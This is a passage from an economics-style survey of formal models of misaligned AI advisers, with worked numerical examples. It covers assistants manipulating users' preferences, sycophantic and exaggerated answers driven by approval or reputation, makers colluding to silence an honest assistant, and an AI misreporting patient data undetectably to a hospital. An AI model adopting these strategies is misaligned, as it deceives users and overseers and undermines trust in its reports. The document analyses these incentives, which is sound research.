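For an investor with p = 0.7, advisers at p̂ = 0.9 and p̂ = 0.5 are equally far from the investor's belief, so the numerator is 0.04 for both. The denominators are 0.82 and 0.50, which makes the losses 0.049 and 0.080. The adviser at 0.9 mostly reports x₁, the number this investor cares about more, while the adviser at 0.5 mixes the two numbers equally and the investor cannot separate them.

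The investor also loses p(1 − p)(Δ² + 2), where Δ is the difference between the average values of x₁ and x₀. This is the cost of not knowing one's own type. Correcting the recommendation cannot reduce it, but conversation can. While they talk, both sides observe a noisy signal of the type:

ds = w dt + σ dB

Here w is 1 for a stock type and 0 for a bond type, and dB is random noise. Huang and Ouyang call 1/σ the prompt quality, since a user who expresses themselves well produces less noise. Talking takes time, so the investor continues only while p lies between two thresholds and asks for a recommendation once p crosses either. Sometimes the investor gets impatient and ends the conversation sooner.

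The adviser may forget part of what it hears. Its memory is κ, between 0 and 1, and its log-odds move κ times as much as the investor's. Suppose both start at 0.5 and the conversation takes the investor to 0.9. An adviser with full memory also reaches 0.9, one with κ = 0.5 reaches 0.75, and one with no memory stays at 0.5. The debiasing costs are 0, 0.036 and 0.32, so even κ = 0.5 removes most of the cost in this example. With very good prompts, a little memory is enough to bring both beliefs close to certainty.

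More memory can hurt if the adviser and the investor start from different beliefs. Suppose the adviser starts at 0.75 and the investor at 0.5, and the conversation moves the investor to 0.75. An adviser with no memory would still be at 0.75 and agree with the investor, but one with full memory would have moved to 0.9.

An adviser without memory should start with a stronger opinion than the investor's, leaning the same way. Suppose the investor starts with a belief of 0.7 and will finish at 0.9 three-quarters of the time and at 0.1 otherwise. The average debiasing cost is 0.207 if the adviser's belief stays at 0.7 and 0.191 if it stays at 0.8. The stronger opinion helps only if the investor knows the adviser's leaning and corrects for it. An investor who simply followed the recommendation would do better with an adviser who shared their belief.

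Huang and Ouyang tested the model's predictions in a simulation based on 500 investor profiles from the 2022 US Survey of Consumer Finances. OpenAI's GPT-5 played both the investor and the adviser. An 11-question questionnaire from the fund company Vanguard supplied the right answer for each profile.

| Stage or condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Investor before any conversation | 71.3 |
| Investor after the conversation, before the recommendation | 85.4 |
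| Investor after the recommendation | 87.0 |
| Adviser sees only the last question and answer | 83.5 |
| Adviser sees the whole conversation | 88.3 |
| Adviser sees the completed questionnaire | 89.8 |

Conversation alone raised accuracy by 14.1 points, and the recommendation added only 1.6. Each extra round of questions added about one point. Accuracy was about one point lower in conversations that the simulation cut short at random, after controlling for length and other factors.

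The gain from memory is easier to trust than the gain from self-discovery, because the simulation controlled what the adviser could read, while the gain from self-discovery depends on whether GPT-5 discovers a preference the way a person does. Each simulated investor also had a fixed right answer, whereas many people in Bakshi and colleagues' survey data changed their answer about risk.

### When the conversation changes the preference

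In all these models, conversation reveals the user's preferences without changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its framework, an assistant's action can change the user's θ as well as the surroundings, so the user may judge the same action differently before and after the assistant takes it.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, but each later one scores +100 by his new ones. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general version for settings with two possible preferences and an irreversible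 change between them. If the user's long-run average satisfaction is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

Planning over a shorter horizon removes some of these incentives and creates others. A system that considers only the next click will favour clickbait, even though users who feel cheated by it click less later. Judging everything by the user's original preferences also fails. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant following that original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, even as he rated every day −10.

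Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts:

| Judgement the assistant tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The user's at the start | Can lock in early wishes or make the user miserable |
| The one the user would have had without the assistant | Rules out helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward harmful influence |
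| The user's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Often permits only inaction |
| The user's immediate reaction | Favours clickbait, and makes the assistant less capable |
| One preference chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can change the user |
| All the preferences the user could come to have, compared with having no assistant | Often permits only inaction |

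They place standard training on human ratings close to the second row, because people rate a response after it has affected them. They doubt that a definitive answer exists, but note that people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without one.

In an assistance game, the shared payoff gives the user a reason to be honest and the assistant a reason to learn θ. But if the assistant can influence θ, it can also raise the payoff by changing θ. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues derive their guarantees by assuming that earlier rounds do not affect later preferences. They also prove that learning has fundamental limits when an adversary can choose preferences in response to earlier play.

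In Huang and Ouyang's formula, the debiasing cost is zero whenever p equals p̂, which the adviser can achieve either by learning what the investor thinks or by persuading the investor to adopt the adviser's belief. Suppose x₁ and x₀ have the same average, the investor's belief is 0.7 and the adviser's is 0.9. The investor's total loss is then 0.47. If the adviser persuades the investor to move to 0.9, the measured loss falls to 0.18, even though neither has learned anything about the investor's type. The model rules this out by letting beliefs change only in response to genuine signals, but a maker that rewarded its assistant for users' confidence in their decisions would have no such safeguard.

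Bias also becomes ambiguous when the conversation changes the user's preferences. Suppose the best share of stocks for a cautious saver is 25%, but after a long conversation the saver has become bold enough that 60% would be best. An assistant that recommends 45% is 20 points too high by the saver's original preference and 15 points too low by the new one.

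## Models of assistants that seek approval or a good reputation

In most of the models so far, the maker gained from what the user did, such as buying a fund. A maker can also gain from what users think of its assistant, because people who like its answers or believe it is reliable keep using it. Economists were studying advisers with this motive long before chatbots existed. Some of these advisers shift their advice towards the listener's opinion, and others away from it.

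### Advisers who want to look good

A worker may conform to the boss's opinion because the boss has nothing else to judge the work by. In Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss has a rough estimate of some number and wants a worker to find a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward the worker only for coming close to the boss's own estimate. A worker who has no idea what the boss thinks does best to report honestly, but one who has picked up a hint shifts the report towards it. Prendergast shows that a firm may prefer to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest.

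A user who writes "I was thinking of about 60% in stocks" and then rates the answer is in the boss's position. If the user gives higher ratings to answers closer to 60%, and the assistant's objective rewards only ratings, the assistant does best by answering 60%, and the user learns nothing. The user would get a more honest answer by not mentioning the figure.

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants, but whom the listener suspects of a bias towards one option. The adviser then has a reason to avoid that option even when it is right, and if reputation matters enough, the advice conveys no information. Similarly, if users suspect that an assistant's maker takes payments from fund companies, the assistant might avoid recommending a good fund. Chen and Ishida (2014) show that unbiased experts can also do the reverse, deliberately taking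 the suspect position for the sake of their reputation, so bluntness does not prove that an adviser is honest.

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) explains why news outlets slant reports towards what their customers already believe. To apply this to assistants, suppose there is a 60% chance that stocks suit a user better than bonds. A reliable assistant always knows which is better, so it says "stocks" 60% of the time. A weaker assistant that is right 70% of the time would say "stocks" only 54% of the time if it reported honestly (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). If the user initially thinks the two kinds of assistant equally likely and expects honest reports, hearing "stocks" makes them 53% sure that they have the reliable one, and hearing "bonds" makes them 47% sure. The weaker assistant therefore improves its reputation by saying "stocks" when its evidence favours bonds.

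The incentive reverses if the user later finds out which was better, because a wrong answer then proves that the assistant is the weaker kind. When its evidence favours bonds, the assistant should say so, because bonds have a 61% chance of being better. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less slant when customers receive independent evidence. They also find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce slant, but this doesn't settle whether two approval-seeking assistants would correct each other.

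Later evidence does not always produce honesty, however. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert whose audience compares the report with what happened, and find that the expert usually still doesn't want to report truthfully. Suppose a user expects the best share of stocks to be 50%, and the assistant's evidence, which is about as reliable as that expectation, points to 70%. The assistant's honest estimate is then 60%. If it doesn't know how good its evidence is, it looks most competent when that evidence seems to have been close to the truth, so it wants the user to think its evidence pointed to 60%. An honest assistant whose evidence pointed to 60% would say 55%, so this one says 55% too.

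Users who understand this stop taking the numbers literally. In *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), even the most informative equilibrium has at most two messages, so the expert can convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani) tested reputational cheap talk in the laboratory. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators expected the truth, but some other behaviour did not fit the theory.

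An adviser can also lean towards the listener's opinion without caring about its own reputation. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser that shares the listener's preferences except that it ignores the value of choosing none of the options. It may recommend an option that looks better to the listener over one that both would prefer. For example, an assistant that wanted a user to buy a fund rather than keep cash might recommend a well-known fund over a better but obscure one that the user would reject.

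Sycophancy can mean telling users what they already believe or what they would like to hear. These can differ, for example when someone hopes for good news but expects bad. Two 2026 models of AI assistants each explain one of these kinds of sycophancy.

### Telling users what they hope is true

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) studies an assistant that knows more than the user about a fact that matters to a political choice. The assistant's objective rewards both accuracy and the user's perceived welfare, which depends on how good things look to the user. The second goal gives the assistant an incentive to tilt its answer towards what the user would like to believe.

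Suppose a user asks how many of every 100 low-paid jobs a rise in the minimum wage would eliminate. A simple formula illustrates the argument, although it is not Egorov and Sonin's own model:

answer = (1 − λ) × true number + λ × number the user hopes for

Here λ is the weight on pleasing the user, say 1/4. A supporter of the rise hopes for 0, so the assistant answers 3 if the true number is 4, and 6 if it is 8. An opponent hopes for 12, so the assistant answers 6 and 9 in the same two cases. For both users, a difference of four jobs in the true number changes the answer by only three, because the assistant shifts its answer more when the truth is further from what the user hopes. If it always shifted by the same amount, its answers would still be slanted, but a difference of four jobs would change them by four.

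Sophisticated users can subtract the slant because they know what they hope for and how much weight the assistant puts on it. But if the answers are at all imprecise, they cannot fully correct for the weaker response to the facts. Suppose users initially expect 6 lost jobs, with a standard deviation of 2, and loose wording adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 to each answer. An honest answer reduces a user's expected squared error from 4 to 0.80. The tilted answer reduces it only to 1.23, because the wording error is larger relative to the part of the answer that reflects the facts. A sophisticated supporter and a sophisticated opponent would agree on average, but both would know less than if the assistant had been honest. If the wording were perfectly precise, they could work out the true number.

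Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about rational users in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Users who update by Bayes' rule can remove the effect of a slant in the assistant's answers only if they also know how it chooses them.

Naive users mistake the slant for information. Suppose the true number is 6, but the supporter reads 4.5 and the opponent reads 7.5. If both expected 6 and treat the answer as honest, their estimates move to 4.8 and 7.2. They asked about the same facts but now disagree because they hoped for different answers. Egorov and Sonin find that this process generates polarization and radicalization.

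Tilted answers can still bring together people who start far apart. If the supporter initially expects 2 and the opponent 10, the same answers move them to 4 and 8, while honest answers would move them to 5.2 and 6.8. This may help explain why *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that AI advice made people's choices converge on average even though the advice was measurably sycophantic.

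Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion does more damage when people's preferences and beliefs diverge than when people already believe what they want to believe, the case that usually worries people about echo chambers. In the formula, if supporters' expectations are right on average, one who hopes for 0 and expects 1 gets an answer that is 0.25 too low on average, while one who hopes for 0 and expects 8 gets an answer that is 2 too low. The assistant talks the second supporter out of part of a realistic worry.

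In Egorov and Sonin's model, better-informed users get more informative and less slanted advice, perhaps because a slanted answer does little to change the mind of someone who already knows the facts. Greater sophistication helps users interpret the advice but can make the advice itself worse. This may happen for a similar reason as in cheap talk, where an assistant gains by slanting its answer further to offset the user's correction.

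### Measuring responsiveness when the facts cannot change

Ideally, a researcher would measure how strongly an assistant responds to the facts by changing the facts and observing how its answer changes. Researchers can't change the effects of a minimum-wage rise, but Egorov and Sonin show how to estimate this response by varying the user's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently.

In the formula, the weights on the true number and on the user's hope add up to one. If changing the stated hope from 0 to 12 raises the answer by 3, the weight on the hope is 1/4 and the weight on the true number is 3/4. An actual assistant may also respond to what the user says they expect. If raising the stated expectation by 4, with the hope unchanged, raises the answer by 0.4, the weight on the expectation is 0.1, which leaves 0.65 for the true number.

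This calculation assumes that the answer would rise by one job if the facts, the hope and the expectation all rose by one job. This assumption is reasonable for a question about a quantity, but it has no obvious equivalent for a question such as whether a policy is fair.

Audits that give simulated users a political identity cannot so easily separate the influence of users' hopes from that of their expectations. *AI Pandering* (2026) uses simulated users with varied political personas to test whether ChatGPT and Grok present different facts to different people. Such an audit can detect tailoring, but a persona may imply both what a user hopes and what they expect, without specifying how much either has changed. To apply Egorov and Sonin's test, researchers would need to state the hope and the expectation separately.

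### Looking as reliable as advertised

Makers of AI assistants advertise their models' best results, such as those in graduate-level mathematics. These results are weak evidence of how well a model answers questions on tax or investment. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) studies a maker that wants users to believe its assistant is as reliable in their domain as advertised. The maker gains nothing directly from the assistant agreeing with users.

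Suppose again that the user expects the best share of stocks to be 50%, and let the standard deviation of that expectation be 10 percentage points. Precision is one divided by the variance. Counting in units of 10 points, the expectation has precision τ₀ = 1. The assistant's evidence has precision τ_L = 1, whereas an assistant as good as advertised would have evidence of precision τ_H = 4. An honest assistant moves from the expectation towards its evidence by the fraction

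β = τ / (τ₀ + τ)

This fraction is 0.5 for the actual assistant and 0.8 for the advertised one. If the evidence points to 70%, the actual assistant would honestly report 60% and the advertised one 66%.

The user doesn't know whether the assistant is as good as advertised or weaker. An assistant as good as advertised reports its estimate honestly. For the weaker one, the maker commits in advance to a policy r. If the assistant's estimate is t away from the user's expectation, its answer is r(t) away. The assistant exaggerates when its answer is further from the expectation than its estimate is, and is sycophantic when the answer is closer. The user knows the policy and checks an answer with some probability, which may depend on how surprising the answer is. A check reveals the true best share.

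The maker maximises the average log odds, in the user's mind, that the assistant is as good as advertised. Cheng and Reshidi show that this is equivalent to minimising a loss with three parts:

loss = D(Q‖P) + D₀ E[α] + E[α (r(t) − t)²] / (2v)

Q is the distribution of the weaker assistant's answers, P is the distribution of the advertised assistant's answers, and α is the probability of a check. E denotes an average, and v is the advertised assistant's average squared error, here 0.2.

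- D(Q‖P), the relative entropy, measures how much the two distributions differ. The weaker assistant's honest answers have a standard deviation of 7.1 points around 50%, compared with 8.9 for the advertised one, so its caution gives it away even if nobody checks.
- D₀ is the average cost of a check when the answer is honest. The weaker assistant's estimates have a typical error of 7.1 points, compared with 4.5 for the advertised one. With these numbers, D₀ = ½(2.5 − 1 − ln 2.5), or about 0.29.
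- The last part is the extra cost of a check when the answer differs from the assistant's own estimate.

Cheng and Reshidi prove that honest reporting never minimises this loss, whatever the pattern of checking. The advertised assistant gives answers far from the user's expectation more often than an honest weaker assistant does, and the ratio of the two frequencies grows without limit as the answers get further from that expectation. Checking an honest answer adds at most D₀ to the loss on average, so checking still leaves an incentive to imitate the advertised assistant for some answers.

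If users check every answer with the same probability a, the best policy multiplies every distance from the expectation by the same factor k, which is always greater than 1. This factor solves

1/k − (β_L/β_H) k = a β_L (k − 1) / (1 − β_H)

Without checking, k = √(0.8/0.5), or about 1.26. The assistant stretches its answers by about 26%, and their distribution exactly matches the advertised one. An estimate of 60% becomes an answer of 62.6%. If users check half of all answers, the stretch falls to 14%. If they check every answer, it is still 9%, as the loss from three policies shows:

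| Policy when users check every answer | Difference in distribution | Cost of lower precision | Cost of distortion | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Stretch by 9% | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Stretch by 26% | 0 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

A small exaggeration reduces the first penalty roughly in proportion to its size, while the penalty for distortion grows with the square of its size. The assistant therefore always does better by exaggerating a little than by being completely honest.

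Gentzkow and Shapiro's weaker source also imitates a better one, but it conforms instead of exaggerating because it can only say "stocks" or "bonds", and a better source names the more likely option more often. A weaker source exaggerates when sources give estimates, because a better source's estimates differ more from what people expected. Cheng and Reshidi note that Ottaviani and Sørensen found a similar incentive to exaggerate for experts who know their own ability.

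### How selective checking turns exaggeration into flattery

Many people accept an answer they expected and check a surprising one more closely. These checks hurt the weaker assistant's reputation on average, so its maker has more reason to favor answers close to what the user expects.

In the stock example, the advertised assistant gives answers very close to 50% only 79% as often as the honest weaker one. When users check all answers equally, the maker wants to match that lower frequency, so it pushes answers away from 50%. If users instead never check an answer that matches their expectation but check nearly every other answer, the checks multiply the appeal of those other answers by e^(−0.29), or about 0.75. The maker's ideal frequency of answers very close to 50% is then 106% of the honest frequency. An honest assistant would confirm users' expectations slightly less often than the maker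 wants, so the best policy must move some answers toward 50%.

More generally, Cheng and Reshidi's second theorem shows that every optimal policy is sycophantic for some estimates if the adjusted ideal puts more answers within some distance of the user's expectation than honesty would. With the numbers used here and a steep enough rise in checking, this condition holds if users check confirming answers less than about 19% of the time. Above that rate, the simple version of the condition no longer guarantees sycophancy.

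They prove in their third theorem that if the advertised reliability is high enough, the assistant is sycophantic over any given range of estimates where checking rises with surprise. As the advertised assistant approaches perfection, the maker only has to minimise the chance of a check multiplied by the average squared error that a check would reveal. Suppose users expect an answer of 50%. They check 20% of answers that match this expectation, and 2 percentage points more for each point of difference. An honest answer of 60% then has a 40% chance of a check. The assistant's own average squared error is 50, so the product is 20. An answer of 58.6% lowers the chance of a check to 37.2% and raises the squared error to about 52, which gives the lowest possible product, 19.3. In this limiting case, the assistant reports any estimate within about 3 points of 50% as 50%.

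The same assistant can be sycophantic in some answers and exaggerate in others. In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, the assistant moves 30% of the way towards its evidence, while the advertised assistant moves 97%. If users check a quarter of all answers, the assistant exaggerates every answer by about 19%. If the chance of a check is instead zero for an answer that matches the user's expectation and rises towards a quarter as answers move away from it, the assistant is sycophantic for about 85% of its estimates. It exaggerates the rest, for which the chance of a check has levelled off.

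The results take users' checking habits as given, but whether those habits are rational depends on the stakes. When answers are honest, a surprising answer is more likely to have come from the better assistant, so users have less reason to doubt it. In the stock example, if a user initially thinks they are equally likely to be talking to either assistant, their typical remaining error is 6.1 points after an answer of 50% and 5.2 points after an answer of 70%. Cheng and Reshidi show that checking surprising answers more often makes sense only if the stakes rise with surprise faster than the uncertainty falls. This could be true of someone who will move their savings only if the answer contradicts their current plan.

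The theory also depends on users knowing the policy, a difficulty it shares with the persuasion models. If users assumed that every answer was honest, bolder answers would always look more reliable, and without checks nothing in the model would limit the exaggeration. Cheng and Reshidi don't test whether any maker trains its assistant this way.

### Why the topic matters

In Cheng and Reshidi's model, sycophancy depends on the assistant's actual reliability on the topic and the reliability its maker advertises. For a fixed advertised reliability below perfection, sycophancy disappears when the assistant is either very unreliable or almost as reliable as advertised. A very unreliable assistant's honest answers cluster around what the user expects, so it has to spread them out to look competent. An assistant that is almost as reliable as advertised has little to lose from being checked.

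The following table shows this for an advertised assistant that moves 80% of the way towards its evidence. Users almost never check confirming answers and almost always check other answers. A guarantee requires the cost of a check to exceed ½ ln(β_H/β_L).

| How far the actual assistant moves towards its evidence | Average cost of a check | Cost needed to guarantee some sycophancy | Guaranteed? |
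|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.04 | No |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.49 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 70% | 0.05 | 0.07 | No |

A larger gap between actual and advertised reliability therefore doesn't always mean more sycophancy. Sycophancy becomes more common if the gap grows because the maker advertises near-perfect reliability, but exaggeration eventually replaces it if the gap grows because the assistant knows almost nothing about the topic.

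Cheng and Reshidi also compare how far answers on two topics shift towards the user's expectation, relative to how much honest answers on each topic vary. When advertised reliability is very high and checking depends on surprise in the same way for both topics, the average shift is larger on the topic where the assistant's uncertainty is greater relative to the variation in honest answers.

They cite a finding that when a user claims to be an expert, language models adopt the user's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. This is consistent with their theory but isn't strong evidence for it, because an honest assistant would also defer more to an apparent expert on a subject it knew less about. To identify sycophancy, researchers need to compare the assistant's answer with what its own information supports after taking the user's claim into account.

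### Telling the explanations apart

Egorov and Sonin's assistant responds to what the user hopes, whereas Cheng and Reshidi's responds to what the user expects. A test could therefore hold the expectation fixed and reverse the hope. Suppose the assistant's honest estimate is that 5 of every 100 low-paid jobs would disappear, and the user says they expect 8. The models then imply these answers:

| Explanation | User hopes for 0 | User hopes for 12 |
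|---|---|---|
| Egorov and Sonin | Below 5 | Above 5 |
| Cheng and Reshidi, equal checking | Below 5 | Below 5 |
| Cheng and Reshidi, selective checking strong enough for sycophancy | Above 5 | Above 5 |

With either column alone, two of the explanations would remain possible. If the assistant has more than one motive, their effects could also offset each other, so a small average distortion would not show that the assistant was honest.

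Another test is to ask questions where the user expects a particular answer but doesn't prefer one, such as the boiling point of an obscure compound. A desire to please the user gives the assistant no reason to distort the answer, but the maker's concern for its reputation still does.

The models also differ on which users get better answers. Egorov and Sonin predict less slanted answers for users who know more about the subject. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the answers depend on how users check them. A group that checked answers at random would get mild exaggeration, while one that checked mainly surprising answers could get flattery. But the maker sets the assistant's policy during training, so a user who says "I verify everything" in a single conversation might not change the answers. A fairer test would compare assistants trained for groups with different checking habits.

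Changes in training could show whether sycophancy comes from seeking approval or from seeking a good reputation. Training on users' ratings can teach a model to agree with users, which would give it an objective much like the one Egorov and Sonin assume. OpenAI partly blamed short-term user feedback for a sycophantic model update that it withdrew in 2025. If approval is the whole explanation, removing the reward for it should remove the sycophancy. Cheng and Reshidi predict that sycophancy would survive that change wherever the maker still wanted to look reliable and users still checked selectively. They also predict that sycophancy would spread if the maker advertised better results in mathematics while the model's answers about tax were no more reliable than before.

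## Models of what users and designers can do about a misaligned assistant

A user who suspects an assistant of flattery, or of pushing its maker's products, can consult other assistants or decide beforehand how much any one answer may change their mind. A hospital or pension provider that uses an assistant can also restrict the information the assistant receives. Models exist for each of these precautions, but most of them require more than a user at home could manage.

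### Consulting several assistants

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user whose assistants all have the wrong objective, but in different ways. As in Bayesian persuasion, each maker fixes its assistant's conversation rule in advance and the user knows the rules. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the payoff on assistant i's objective. The result depends on some weighted average of the assistants' payoffs coming close to the user's:

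|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, and c is a constant. This means the user's payoff function lies within ε of the convex hull of the assistants' functions, apart from a constant shift. No single assistant's function has to be close to the user's, and the user doesn't have to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose assistants all promote good treatment, but each also favours the drugs of the company behind it. If every company has an assistant, averaging across the assistants cancels out the favouritism.

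Suppose a user must choose between fund A and fund B, which are equally likely to be the right one. The right fund is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0. Each fund's maker values the user's payoff plus its own commission, which is 10 for A's maker if the user buys A and 4 for B's maker if the user buys B. With a weight of 2/7 on A's maker and 5/7 on B's, the average commission is 20/7 whichever fund the user buys. The weighted average of the makers' payoffs therefore differs from the user's payoff only by a constant, so ε is zero.

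Suppose both assistants say nothing useful and the user buys A. If B's maker made its assistant fully honest, the user would always buy the right fund. B's maker would gain 0.5 from the user's better choice and 2 in commission, so silence is not an equilibrium. A's maker would lose 4.5 from the same change. With the weights above, the weighted average of the two changes is 0.5, which equals the user's gain. So whenever honesty would help the user, at least one maker gains by making its assistant honest. If the weighted average matches the user's payoff only to within ε, the user can fall short by up to 2ε.

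Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result, each covering every equilibrium among the makers:

| What the user does | What else must hold | Shortfall compared with a perfectly aligned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to all the assistants and makes the best use of their answers | An aligned assistant could lead the user to exactly the best action | At most 2ε |
| Honestly reports their current estimates in every round, then usually but not always picks the option that looks best | The user's and the assistants' information overlaps enough | 2ε, plus losses from imprecise estimates and imprecise choices |
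| Tests every assistant in advance and uses only the best one | Nothing | At most 2ε |

The guarantee for the user who reports estimates each round is very weak for conversations of realistic length. For a choice between two options with payoffs between 0 and 1, the theorem requires about 120 trillion rounds to ensure with 95% probability that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of what both sides' information supports. Estimates may converge much faster in real conversations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

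### Does an average of assistants resemble the user?

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a weighted average of assistants matches a user's preferences better than a single assistant. For 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, they used a GPT-4.1 mini model as the user and created the assistants by rewording its instructions in 100 ways. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single assistant. For films in the MovieLens dataset, with average human ratings as the user's preferences, the reduction was about 71%. An unweighted average did worse on MovieLens than the best single assistant. Results were similar when the assistants judged from different standpoints, such as those of a utilitarian or an action-film fan.

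The opinion-poll test used OpinionQA, a dataset of Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys. The best non-negative combination of nine language models came closer to individual respondents than the best single model did.

These tests make the condition more plausible, but they don't show that ε is small. The researchers fitted the weights to minimise the average squared error, while the theorem depends on the largest error over all actions and states. The tests also compare opinions and ratings, whereas the theorem is about what makers want users to do.

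In simulated markets of up to six assistants, users who picked the best assistant always did at least as well as the theorem predicts. In most cases, adding just a second assistant improved results significantly.

### Where competition fails

Competition can't remove a bias that all the assistants share. If the user with two funds could also keep their money in cash, each maker would earn a commission on its own fund but nothing on cash. Any weighted average of their payoffs would therefore favour at least one of the funds over cash. The doctor has the same problem when a patient needs no drug, since each company gains from prescriptions of its own drug but gains nothing when the doctor doesn't prescribe.

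In the earlier example of a fund that suits 30% of users, suppose several makers each earn 1 from every sale, whichever assistant gave the advice, and all their assistants use the three-in-seven rule. No other rule sells more to a user who picks one assistant, so no maker has a reason to change, and the user gains nothing from the advice however many assistants there are. If makers instead earned money only when the user chose their own assistant, each could win all the users by being slightly more honest than the rest, and this would continue until all the assistants told the truth.

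Shared bias also makes assistants' mistakes less likely to cancel out. Collina and colleagues calculate how many assistants are enough if each maker tries to match the user's payoff but makes independent, random errors. With ten actions and ten states, 415 assistants give an ε of 0.1 with 95% probability. Real markets have far fewer leading models, and makers that train on similar text and ratings probably make similar mistakes.

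Makers could also collude. In the two-fund example, A's maker loses 4.5 if B's assistant becomes honest, while B's maker gains only 2.5. If A's maker paid B's maker 3 to keep B's assistant quiet, both would be better off. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because an equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one maker at a time.

The user must also be able to tell the assistants apart. If assistant B became honest and the user didn't know, they might keep buying A, and B's maker would gain nothing from the change.

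Consulting several assistants may not help a user if each maker assumes the user consults no other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability two-thirds, and the two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's. The prosecutor expects a conviction anyway and reveals nothing. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to win an acquittal in every innocent case and half of the guilty ones. The judge is then right two-thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone.

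An ordinary user can easily ask three assistants the same question, but can't learn the rules they follow in conversation or lead their developers to expect a comparison. An employer that tests several assistants before buying one is in a better position, and a consumer organisation could publish the results of such tests for everyone else.

### Choosing between an expert and a quack

In these models, makers care about what the user does, not what the user thinks of the assistant, so the results don't cover assistants that seek approval. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study two advisers who want only to be chosen, an expert who knows the answer and a quack who knows nothing. Their main application is to chatbots whose answers human raters compare during training.

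Suppose the best share of savings to hold in stocks is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The user's rough estimate is off by at most 25 points, so any answer further than that from the estimate must be wrong. In the best equilibrium for the user, the expert tells the truth and the quack names a number at random. The user can rule out the quack's answer 58% of the time. Otherwise, both answers are equally likely to be right. Overall, the user picks the expert 79% of the time.

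This equilibrium depends on how the user chooses between two plausible answers. A quack that says 50% passes the user's check half the time, but one that says 100% passes a quarter of the time. If the user chose between plausible answers at random, the quack would stay near the middle. Instead, the user favours the more extreme answer. When the quack's answer passes the check, the user picks it 42% of the time if it is 50% and 83% of the time if it is 100%. The quack's overall chance of being picked is 21% with either answer, so it has no reason to pander.

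In Ottaviani and Sørensen's models, experts whose payoff is their reputation usually distort what they report. Here the expert stays honest because the user must choose someone and can decide whom to favour when the evidence is evenly balanced. The user also gives surprising answers an advantage, unlike the users in Cheng and Reshidi's model, whose selective checking encouraged flattery.

A quack with a good reputation is more cautious. If the user initially thinks an adviser has a 60% chance of being the expert, but it is actually the quack, it names only numbers between 17% and 83%. Hörner and Onuchic suggest that a well-regarded chatbot without the relevant information should likewise make safer, more sycophantic errors than a less trusted one.

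They also prove that neither a longer debate nor any selection rule announced in advance would help the user pick the expert more often. But the user has to know that one of the two advisers is better informed. Anyone can reject an answer that contradicts something they know. Favouring extreme answers at exactly the right rate is much harder, and users have no incentive to try because the two plausible answers are equally likely to be right. One user's habits would also barely affect an assistant trained on thousands of people's choices, but a company that runs such comparisons could build the rule into its scoring.

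### Restricting what the assistant sees

Sometimes there is only one assistant, and nobody knows whether it is aligned. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that handing over every decision to it requires near-perfect alignment, but handing over particular kinds of problems can be rational even if it is moderately misaligned, as long as it is accurate enough.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies how to limit the damage an AI could do by choosing what information it sees. For example, a hospital must decide which details about its patients to give an AI that advises on treatment. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital knows that 40% of patients need treatment, but not how another detail, such as diet, relates to that need. The AI reports this relationship,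 and its report must be consistent with the known 40%.

Suppose the detail divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the hospital's payoff is 0.4. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group does and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, which is the correct overall share, so the hospital notices nothing wrong. It treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and its payoff is −0.6.

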